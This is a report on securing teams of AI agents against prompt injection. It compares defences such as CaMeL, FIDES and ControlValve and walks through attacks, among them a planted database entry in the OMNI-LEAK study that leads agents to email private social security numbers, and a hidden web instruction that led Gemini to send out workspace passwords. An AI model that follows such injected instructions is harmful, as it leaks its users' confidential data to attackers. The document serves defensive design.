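Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The displayed summary can also contain text that deceives the user, such as a request for the analyst to paste the forecast into a website.

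In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness and published CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the weakness with a user who asks to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document, but the quarantined model does the lookup. An instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

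In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which. This record shows that Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter can apply a policy such as "send documents only to known recipients" or ask the user to approve the address.

CaMeL protects a single agent. As the "boundary laundering" attack showed, the protection fails when one agent's untrusted result becomes part of another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by dividing each handoff into a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and variables, which it can't read. For the takeover job, the orchestrator's program might be:

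```
notes = research_agent(
    message="Find market shares and prices of similar deals")
workbook = spreadsheet_agent(
    message="Build a five-year forecast from the accounts")
memo = document_agent(
    message="Write a memo from the notes and the workbook",
    variables={"notes": notes, "workbook": workbook})
```

The interpreter refuses any call to another agent if the message depends on a tool's output. If the notes contain a request for the customer list, that request can't become part of the spreadsheet agent's assignment, because the notes can be passed only as a variable. The document agent's planning model is told that the notes exist, while the agent's quarantined model reads them and drafts the text.

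With this change, none of the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test succeeded, compared with 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. The test used no policies on data, so it shows that outside text could not add steps to a plan. The text can still corrupt a value, as in Bob's case, or affect which of the plan's existing steps are carried out. If the plan says to open the contracts whenever the notes mention a lawsuit, a web page that describes a made-up lawsuit can cause an agent to open them.

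### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much ordinary work CaMeL prevents vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival defence completed 59.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a smaller drop in completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating messages from variables lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the strongest two. The planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first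 had to add a description of every tool's output. A firm would have to do the same for its own tools.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

Turning off the policies lets the system complete some of the tasks it otherwise couldn't, but it also lets attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

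One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. The plan was fixed, as CaMeL requires, but whoever wrote the file could still choose the actions. An analyst who tells the agents to "follow the seller's guide to the data room" could cause the same problem.

### Labels that travel with data

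FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define them as follows:

- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data.
- The confidentiality label lists the people who may see the data.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people on both reader lists may see it. If the lists are R₁ and R₂, the result's list is R₁ ∩ R₂. For example, if the analyst, a partner and a lawyer may see the contracts, and the analyst, the partner and an accountant may see the tax file, then only the analyst and the partner may see a summary of both.

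The data in the takeover job could have these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's request | Trusted | Deal team |
| Research agent's brief | Trusted | Anyone, once the analyst releases it |
| Web article | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Research notes | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Data room | Untrusted | Deal team |
| Workbook | Untrusted | Deal team |
| Memo | Untrusted | Deal team |

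The data room is untrusted because the seller chose its contents. The brief draws on the analyst's request, which only the deal team may see, so it needs a release, which security specialists call declassification. FIDES normally treats the user's request as public, which avoids this step but would not keep the firm's interest in the company secret.

Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data led to it. Another allows an agent to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to see the data.

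The second rule stops the theft of the customer list. The research agent can put anything it knows into a web address, so the firm should treat any message to that agent as public. The customer names carry the label "deal team", so the software blocks the handoff from the spreadsheet agent to the research agent. Rewording or encoding the names would not help the attacker, because the label depends on where the data came from. The first rule could stop the theft earlier. If the firm classes opening the customer list as a serious action, a request that began in a web article can't trigger it.

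Labels can also let through a legitimate request that Muruaga's rule on sequences of actions would block. When a program rejects Tarnbrook's 2024 revenue and requests the 2025 figure, the request depends only on a public record and a required year that the developer can mark as public. The research agent may therefore receive it. If the spreadsheet agent wrote the same request after reading the accounts, the request would inherit the accounts' label and be blocked.

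### Why a summary inherits every label

A summary can depend on a source without repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where parts of the source appear in the result, from implicit influence, where the source only affects the agent's decision to produce it. For example, if a planted article claims that a competitor's lawsuit is over and the document agent therefore leaves the lawsuit out of the memo, the article has changed the memo without any of its text appearing there.

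Establishing which sources influenced a model's sentence is hard, so the safe rule is to count everything in the model's context as an influence. *SafeFlow* (2026) applies this rule between agents by copying labels along with each message. A model's explanation can never remove a label, because a hijacked agent could otherwise argue that its own output was harmless.

The drawback is that labels only become stricter as work continues. Zou and colleagues give the example of a session containing a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from the web (untrusted and public). Combining the three labels makes the whole session untrusted and secret, although no single item in it was both. The takeover memo also ends up untrusted and secret, so under the two rules no agent could email it to the bank without someone's approval.

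*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how this "label creep" depends on the design of a team. The researchers simulated tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents, without using a language model, and measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or were made by an agent that had already received some. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, sending everything through an orchestrator raised this share by about 5 percentage points over the best possible arrangement. Direct links between all the agents did not raise it, because no agent in the middle picked up labels from messages meant for others.

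Using more agents also reduced the spread but added links to monitor. Fully connecting n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to particular agents helped in every arrangement, and the takeover team already does this by letting only the spreadsheet agent open the data room. The research notes should also go straight to the document agent, so they don't make the orchestrator's later assignments untrusted. Bypassing the orchestrator conflicts with the earlier evidence that a central coordinator catches errors, but a separate agent could check the notes instead. Even the best arrangement left much of the work under strict labels, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax them.

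### Ways to limit the spread of labels

Like CaMeL, FIDES uses variables, but it hides data in them only when showing the data would make the label on the agent's conversation stricter. If the agent needs to know what is in a variable, it can open it and accept the stricter label, or ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight companies at most three. That is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can accept such an answer even when the text behind it is untrusted. The answer can still be wrong. For example, an attacker could influence the valuation by getting the model to answer "no" when asked whether a competitor's figures are audited.

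Zou and colleagues propose AgentKernel, a system that labels each item in an agent's memory separately. It divides a conversation into segments with known sources, extracts the facts worth keeping and works out which segments support each fact. It then looks for the least strict label that is still valid. In the example above, the user's preference would stay trusted and public even though the agent had also read a private email and a web page.

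Labelling each item separately gives up some security compared with labelling the whole session. If an attacker writes text that obscures where one source ends and another begins, an item may get a label that is too permissive. Zou and colleagues accept this risk because they consider session labels unusable in practice, and they separately limit what tools can do in case a label is wrong.

### How FIDES performed

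Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on.

These counts leave out a few cases that AgentDojo scores as successful attacks, including some where the planted text changed what the agent wrote without changing its actions or leaking data. That is reasonable for a test of theft and unwanted actions, but a seller who wants a more favourable memo needs only to change what the agent writes.

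FIDES also does not cover information that leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the research agent looked up an industry only when the data room contained a certain contract, someone who could see its searches would learn that the contract existed.

The checks reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
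|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered more than half of the lost task completion in office work, over a third in Slack and about a quarter in banking, but it lowered task completion in travel. The rules allowed most travel actions even without this step, and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

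The remaining losses depend on the kind of task. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, the agent has to read something before it can know which steps to take. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES is designed to refuse these. Costa and colleagues did not test the restricted answers, which are meant for such cases, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

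### A map of permitted calls

Besides labelling data, a developer can restrict the order in which agents call one another. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) introduces ControlValve, which generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents and a set of rules for each call, then enforces both while the agents work. It is based on control-flow integrity, an older defence that keeps a program on paths set in advance so that an attacker who corrupts its data can't divert it.

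For the takeover job, the graph and its rules might look like this:

| Caller | May call | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Research agent | The assignment names only public companies, figures and years |
| Orchestrator | Spreadsheet agent | The task concerns the accounts, forecasts or debt |
| Orchestrator | Document agent | The notes and the workbook are ready |
| Document agent | Spreadsheet agent | The query refers to a cell in the workbook |

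A sequence of calls is allowed only if every call in it appears in the graph and meets its condition. The developer should generate the graph before the research agent opens its first page, so that nothing on a page can add a route to the graph.

The theft of the customer list then fails at two points. The orchestrator can't ask the spreadsheet agent for the list, because customers are not among the permitted subjects. The spreadsheet agent also has no route to the research agent. An attacker could still try to send the names back through the orchestrator, but they would not meet the condition on research assignments.

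The conditions matter more than the routes. If the second condition required only that the task "help with the valuation", a request for the customer list would probably pass. The graph also does not stop a false growth rate from going from the notes to the memo by a permitted route.

Jha and colleagues developed ControlValve after finding a common alternative unreliable. In that approach, another model judges whether each call is related to the user's goal and likely to further it. They got attacks past such checks even when advanced models did the judging. They blame vague definitions of what furthers the goal, and the judging model having only part of the context. They also argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems.

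### When the plan has to change

Research is useful partly because its findings can change what to look for next. If the research agent discovers that two competitors have just merged, it should look for the merged company's accounts, a step nobody could have included in a plan that morning. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed plans are too brittle for work like this. Even a harmless error, such as an outdated interface to a website, can leave the agent with no permitted next step.

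They also argue that the usual tests hide the problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, therefore wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all do. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice to log in before paying. An agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish. The table gives the share of tasks completed without any attack:

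| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

CaMeL also stopped every attack, but its agent completed no tasks, so that result means little. Progent adjusts the agent's permissions as the agent works, and when many tools were available, it gradually blocked the ones the agent needed. DRIFT starts with a plan and has a model decide whether each departure from it is acceptable. Fewer than 6% of attacks succeeded against DRIFT, compared with 12% to 38% without a defence. Some of the researchers behind AgentDyn also developed DRIFT.

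The test is deliberately hard on fixed plans. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results don't cover systems in which a person can approve an unplanned step. The models in the table are older, but Li and colleagues report that the defences were also ineffective with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL, but a stronger model can't help much if it has to write the plan before the necessary information exists.

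In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, some of the researchers behind FIDES reply to this kind of criticism (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They acknowledge that defences like FIDES and CaMeL can lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they consider the usual comparison unfair because, in practice, an agent without such a defence has to ask a person before every serious action, whereas FIDES has to ask only when an action breaks a policy.

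They therefore counted the tasks that agents could complete without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before each serious action completed 24.3% of tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid breaking the policies, completed 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when both could ask for help (73.2% against 75.7%), but it needed about half as many approvals.

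Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This saves time, but a careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval because an endorsed document can influence every later action. The results also assume that people reject harmful requests, whereas Claude Code's users approved nearly everything.

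As a compromise, Xiang and colleagues suggest letting the plan change only if another component approves. They accept that a model may have to make this judgement, provided it never reads the outside text. In the merged-competitors example, the model might see only a short form: "one more search; subject: a public company; data-room access: none". An attacker would find it hard to fit a persuasive argument into those fields, but could still choose which company to name. When the system can't tell what the user wants, it should ask.

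### Which defence suits which agent

The spreadsheet agent is best suited to a fixed plan because the steps of building a forecast are largely the same for every company and this agent holds the most valuable data. A quarantined model can read the accounts and return revenue, costs and debt as numbers with a currency and a year, while the planning model writes the formulas without reading the seller's documents. If a document has an unexpected layout, the agent can stop and ask the analyst.

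The research agent needs to follow leads, so a fixed plan would make it much less useful. The firm should let it change its plan freely, but should restrict what it can receive and what happens to its results. The agent gets no confidential data, its notes are labelled "untrusted", and other agents may use them as information but not as instructions. A planted page can still mislead the agent or waste its time.

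The document agent has to combine the notes with the workbook, so the text cannot be hidden from every model. But the agent does not need tools that have serious consequences, and software can require the analyst's approval before the memo leaves the deal team.

Labels could also help guard against the seller's false growth rate. The firm could class any change to the forecast's main assumptions as a serious action that requires trusted data. The analyst would then have to endorse a growth rate from a web article before the spreadsheet agent could enter it. This rule would also delay accurate figures from the web, but a valuation usually depends on only a few such assumptions, and the analyst ought to check those anyway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified signature might justify a less strict label, so the firm could automatically accept figures from accounts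 that a competitor has digitally signed, while still holding back those from an unsigned market article.

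## The attack surface compared with a single agent's

A single agent doing the whole takeover job sends no messages to other agents, so an attacker can't hide instructions in them. But it has access to every document and tool at once. A fair comparison has to cover the whole attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take data from it.

In the table below, the single agent has one sandbox with the data room, the templates and web access. The team is the orchestrator and the three subagents, under the file and network access rules described earlier.

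| | One agent with every tool | Four agents in separate sandboxes | What the split does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Web pages and the seller's documents | The same pages and documents, plus every message and file the agents exchange | Adds the handoffs; moves web pages away from the agent with the data room |
| Channels between agents | None | 6 to 12 | Adds them |
| Credentials | One set that opens everything | A narrower set for each agent, issued from a central point | Removes the full set from the subagents; moves it to the centre |
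| Exits for data | Web requests, the memo and the workbook | Web requests from the research agent only, the memo and the workbook | Removes the direct route from the data room to the web |
| Blast radius of one hijacked agent | The data room, the web and both outputs | Research agent: its brief, its notes and the web. Spreadsheet agent: the data room and the workbook. Document agent: the notes, the workbook and the memo | Shrinks it for each subagent; moves much of the risk to the orchestrator, which can give all of them orders |
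| Shared machinery | One sandbox and one log | The message layer, the gateway and the program that copies files | Adds it |

The web pages and the seller's documents are in both columns, and they may be the easiest route for an attacker. Paul and Nandy list 14 ways to attack their team of six agents. Seven of these use messages between agents or the orchestrator's coordination, so they don't apply to a single agent. But attacks through the output of tools, which a single agent also reads, succeeded most often, in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for attacks through messages and 28% for attacks on coordination.

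Longer lists of threats exist, but their length is weak evidence of risk. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) sort 193 threats into nine categories in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They had a generative AI model propose the threats and told it to explain how each one differs from the known risks of a single model, so a long list was almost guaranteed. They then scored 16 security frameworks against the list. The highest score was 65.3%, for a framework from the software-security foundation OWASP.

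A workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, which encourages people to approve them without reading them. Each agent's screen may also show only that agent's tool calls, so nobody sees the whole sequence.

### Six channels or twelve

A link between two agents has two one-way channels, one in each direction. If all messages go through the orchestrator, each of the three subagents has one channel to it and one from it, which makes 6. If every agent may write to every other, the four agents have 4 × 3 = 12 channels. For n agents, the totals are 2(n − 1) and n(n − 1), so a team of ten has 18 or 90.

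The takeover team has 9 channels. Six run to and from the orchestrator, one carries notes from the research agent to the document agent, and two carry queries between the document and spreadsheet agents, one in each direction.

For data theft, the direction of the channels matters more than their number. Only the research agent can contact the web, so stolen data has to reach it first. Three of the 12 channels lead to the research agent, but only one of the 6 does. If the orchestrator sends the research brief before it has received anything from the data room, and the firm then closes the channel to the research agent, the customer list can't leave by this route. Software would then have to check any follow-up questions before the research agent received them.

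*The Show-Up Attack* (2026) tests a similar restriction as a defence against subagents that try to win over their supervisor. Each subagent may contact only the supervisor, so it can return results but can't delegate work to other subagents. This reduces the number of channels, but a hijacked subagent can still mislead the supervisor through the results channel, which has to stay open.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

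In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Willison distrusts products sold to detect such attacks, because catching 95% of them is a failing grade in web security. He advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities.

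| | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spreadsheet agent | Yes | Yes, from the seller | No |
| Document agent | Yes | Yes, in the notes | Only in the memo |
| Orchestrator | Yes, in the finished files | Yes, in what subagents report | Only through the research agent's assignments and the finished files |

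No subagent can both open the data room and contact the web, but handoffs can recombine these capabilities, as the last row shows. If an assignment contains a customer's name, the research agent will search the web for it and leak the name.

Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar attack, which the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. PromptArmor hid an instruction in tiny print on a web page. Gemini, the model running in Antigravity, read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and had a browser subagent send them to a malicious site. The subagent was separate from the main agent, but it accepted whatever the main agent gave it.

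### Two calculations that seem to disagree

Simple arithmetic can make the team look either worse or better than a single agent. In the two illustrations below, the probabilities are invented, and the single agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked.

| Illustration | Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one hijacked agent is enough | Each of four exposed agents independently has a 2% chance of being hijacked | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |
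| B: harm needs a chain | Three steps succeed with chances of 2%, 30% and 50% | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.3% |

The starting figure of 2% is realistic for one attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

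The assumption of independence is much weaker, because the four agents may all run the same model. If a given wording fools either all of them or none, the result in Illustration A falls to 2%, the single agent's figure, because four identical agents are no easier to fool than one. The result in Illustration B rises, because a text that has fooled the first agent will probably fool the next, and in this extreme case the result is also 2%.

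Using different models gives only partial protection. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a much smaller study, also found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work on others. In one test, a prompt failed in all five trials, but revealed sensitive information in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. A persistent attacker is therefore more likely to succeed than in either illustration.

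Illustration A also assumes that all four agents read text from outsiders. In the takeover team, only the research and spreadsheet agents do so directly. If each of their sources carries a 2% risk, the chance that at least one agent is hijacked is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. A single agent that reads both sources has the same 4% chance of being hijacked. The two builds then differ mainly in what the attacker can do after a hijack, which this calculation doesn't cover.

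### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested what a single planted database entry can do to a team of agents. An orchestrator directs a database agent and a notification agent that sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. Access controls let the database agent open the private table only for a user with permission.

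The attacker has no permission, and asking for the numbers directly would fail. Instead, the attacker writes an instruction into the department-name field of the public table and waits. The attack then takes four steps:

1. A user with permission asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted entry and fetches the numbers from the private table.
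3. Its answer tells the orchestrator to send the numbers to an outside address.
4. The orchestrator passes this on, and the notification agent sends the email.

The access controls work correctly throughout, because the agent is acting for someone who may see the numbers.

The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database's structure and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes (5, 20 and 100 rows per table), and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

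Four of the five models leaked data at least once. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, often called the planted text suspicious. An attacker who didn't know the structure of the small database succeeded on average once in 7 queries with GPT-4.1 mini and once in 42 with GPT-4.1. The researchers note that even a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days.

They also compared a single database agent with the same agent under an orchestrator. Neither arrangement had a notification agent, so the planted instruction was to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. The results table gives the expected number of queries per successful attack when the attacker doesn't know the structure, so a lower number is better for the attacker.

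| Model | Small: alone → with orchestrator | Medium: alone → with orchestrator | Large: alone → with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 → 8 | 25 → 10 | 42 → 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 → 42 | 250 → 46 | 167 → 63 |
| o4-mini | 250 → 225 | 250 → 500 | never → 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never → 78 | never → 450 | never → 500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 → 24 | 30 → 41 | 39 → 62 |

The orchestrator made the attack easier in 11 of the 15 comparisons and harder in 4, including all three with Gemini. Many of these differences are based on few successes. Each figure comes from about 500 runs, so a figure of 450 or 500 means one success. With the orchestrator, successes rose from about 3 to 12 for GPT-4.1 on the small database and fell from about 13 to 8 for Gemini on the large one.

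Attackers who knew the structure needed far fewer queries in both arrangements. The orchestrator again reduced the number they needed in most comparisons, though usually by only a few. Even Claude Sonnet 4 working alone failed against these attackers after 10 to 15 queries.

With this orchestrator, the database agent still read the attacker's text and could still open the private table, just as it could alone. The comparison therefore tests the effect of putting another model in front of a vulnerable agent, not the effect of removing some of that agent's access.

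The larger teams, which had a notification agent, can't be compared with the lone agent because the attack on them had a different goal. It asked for an email to an outsider, which may have changed how the models reacted. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack that involved an email but not every attack that involved copying, and Naik and colleagues suspect that its safety training covered suspicious email addresses. The emailing teams can be compared with one another, and among them more agents did not consistently mean more risk. Adding a report agent and a scheduling agent barely affected GPT-4.1 mini, had mixed effects on GPT-4.1, and at least doubled the number of queries needed with Gemini when the attacker didn't know the team's structure.

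All five models date from 2025. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack on a team running the newer GPT-5.2, with the CaMeL defence on each agent. The attack failed in all five trials, and the team still answered every ordinary question correctly.

### A weak reader and a strong orchestrator

Naik and colleagues also mixed models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the subagents, attacks succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the stronger model did not treat it as suspicious. With the roles reversed, attacks never succeeded in four of the six conditions and needed 84 and 250 queries in the other two. This complicates the earlier advice to let cheap models read widely and a strong model write.

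Current products can have the same weakness. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code, with Opus 5 as orchestrator and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as subagents, and Codex, with two versions of GPT-5.6. Using the same 180 facts, it compared runs where the orchestrator did the work itself with runs where it had to delegate, and some failures appeared only with delegation. Explicit instructions addressed to AI readers failed in every setup, and only less obvious manipulation succeeded. The experiment used one kind of document and one run per task. The subagents also ran different models from the orchestrators, so the results can't separate the effect of delegating from that of using a weaker reader.

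### Splits that take something away

The split worked much better when the agent that read untrusted text had no access to the dangerous tool. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, started with an email assistant that could read and send messages. They tried 22,899 different attacks on it, using GPT-5 mini, and 649 succeeded. They then divided the assistant into a reader, which opened the emails and summarised them but could not send anything, and an actor, which could send emails but saw only the summaries.

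| Arrangement | Successes among the 649 attacks |
|---|---|
| One agent, free text | 649 |
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 |
| Reader and actor, free text | 2 |
| Reader and actor, structured summary | 0 |

The 649 attacks were chosen because they had already succeeded against the single agent. Some would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence, so the table overstates the improvement. Nobody adapted the attacks to the new design either. In the full design, 63.7% of the summaries still contained material from the attack, and an attacker who knew about the actor could tailor that material to it. The gap between 92 and 2 is still large, and suggests that separating the tools mattered more than the format of the handoff.

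*Twin Agent* (2026) uses a similar division for longer tasks. One agent explores untrusted material and can send only compact hints to a second agent, which has the important tools. The pair kept most of the usefulness of an undefended agent, and attacks on it succeeded much less often. Developers can adjust the balance between security and usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain. The design offers no formal guarantee of security, so stronger attacks might succeed.

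Dividing the tools among agents doesn't have to reduce performance on harmless tasks much. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents without adding a defence, five models completed 71.7% of these tasks on average, compared with 71.0% for single agents.

But dividing the work by speciality does not reliably make a system safer. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared a single GPT-4o agent with teams of specialists on two tests of harmful computer use. On BrowserART, the single agent completed 10.0% of the harmful tasks, and a team whose members could all talk to one another completed fewer. On OS-Harm, every team did worse than the single agent:

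| Arrangement | Harmful tasks completed on OS-Harm |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 4.5% |
| Specialists around an orchestrator | 9.1% |
| All agents connected | 13.6% |
| Agents in a chain | 15.9% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of only 44 tasks, where they would represent 2, 4, 6 and 7 tasks. The ranking is therefore uncertain, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the contrast between the two tests is a reason not to assume that one arrangement is always safest.

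### How a team combines its agents' proposals

In some teams, several agents look at the same request and each proposes an action. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for choosing which actions the system takes. The permissive rule allows an action if any agent proposes it, while the consensus rule requires at least half of the agents to propose it. The table shows how often attackers compromised the system, next to the rate that the formula 1 − (1 − 0.24)ⁿ gives for n independent agents.

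| Agents | Any agent is enough | Formula | At least half must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 33% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 41% |
| 7 | 86% | 85% | 48% |

The permissive results match the formula almost exactly, as in Illustration A. The consensus results are harder to explain, because the paper reports that four or more of the seven agents failed together in 48% of trials. If each agent fails in 24% of trials, an average of 1.68 agents fail per trial, so four or more can fail together in at most 1.68 ÷ 4 = 42% of trials, however closely their failures are linked. With independent failures, the figure would be only 6%. The agents in the larger groups may have been individually weaker, since the same paper gives rates of 31% to 37% for the three models under attack. It seems safe to conclude that requiring agreement is better than letting any agent trigger an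 action, but it's less clear whether seven agents that must agree are riskier than one.

The takeover agents do different jobs and don't vote, so these rates don't apply to them directly. The rule for accepting findings would matter if the firm ran four research agents on the same question. If the orchestrator puts any agent's finding into the forecast, an attacker has four chances. It is harder to get a false figure accepted if two agents must report the same one, provided they didn't read the same page.

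### Cleaner output, more copies inside

A team of agents may put less confidential material in its final output than a single agent does, but spread more of it internally. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 tasks in health care, finance, law and business. Each task ran once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. A typical task came with 29 sensitive facts and needed only 3 of them. The study counted any appearance of an unneeded fact as a leak.

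| Where an unneeded fact appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Any of the places measured | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the runs, the pair's final output was clean but the messages or shared memory contained something they shouldn't have, so a firm that checked only the memo would miss it.

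These leaks are needless sharing rather than theft, half of the tasks involved no attacker, and the models were from 2024. But every extra copy gives an attacker another place to find the data. If the spreadsheet agent sends the document agent the full customer list, the names may also end up in the message log, which is probably open to more employees than the data room is. In a trial on 120 tasks, a filter on internal messages and memory cut these leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

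### When to split the job

To stop theft, the firm should split the job only if the split takes a capability away from each exposed agent. Cheng and Tsao's split did this, but the orchestrator in OMNI-LEAK did not. For the takeover job, the research agent must therefore have no route to the data room, and confidential data must have no unchecked route back to the research agent.

Shared access can cancel the benefit. If the subagents inherit the orchestrator's tools or work on the same disk, the firm has added up to 12 channels without reducing what an attacker can reach. A single agent would then be the better choice, because the firm would have fewer places to watch and no summaries that hide where a sentence came from.

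The orchestrator needs the most protection in any version of the team. It should have no tools except those for assigning work, and should run a model at least as robust as the others. The research agent should also run a strong model, despite the cost, because the other agents see the web only through its paraphrases.

Splitting the work among agents protects much less against the seller's false growth rate, which passes from a web page into the forecast in both designs. The team may even be more vulnerable, because a single agent can reread the original page, while the spreadsheet agent has only a record of it.

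A firm worried mainly about theft could use a simpler setup, in which one agent does all the web research first and software then permanently cuts off its network access before it opens the data room. A planted instruction might still distort the memo, but the agent could no longer send the customer list to a website. The job would take longer, and the agent could not go back to the web for a missing figure. That may be acceptable for a single memo, but a firm that screens fifty companies would have more reason to build the team of agents.
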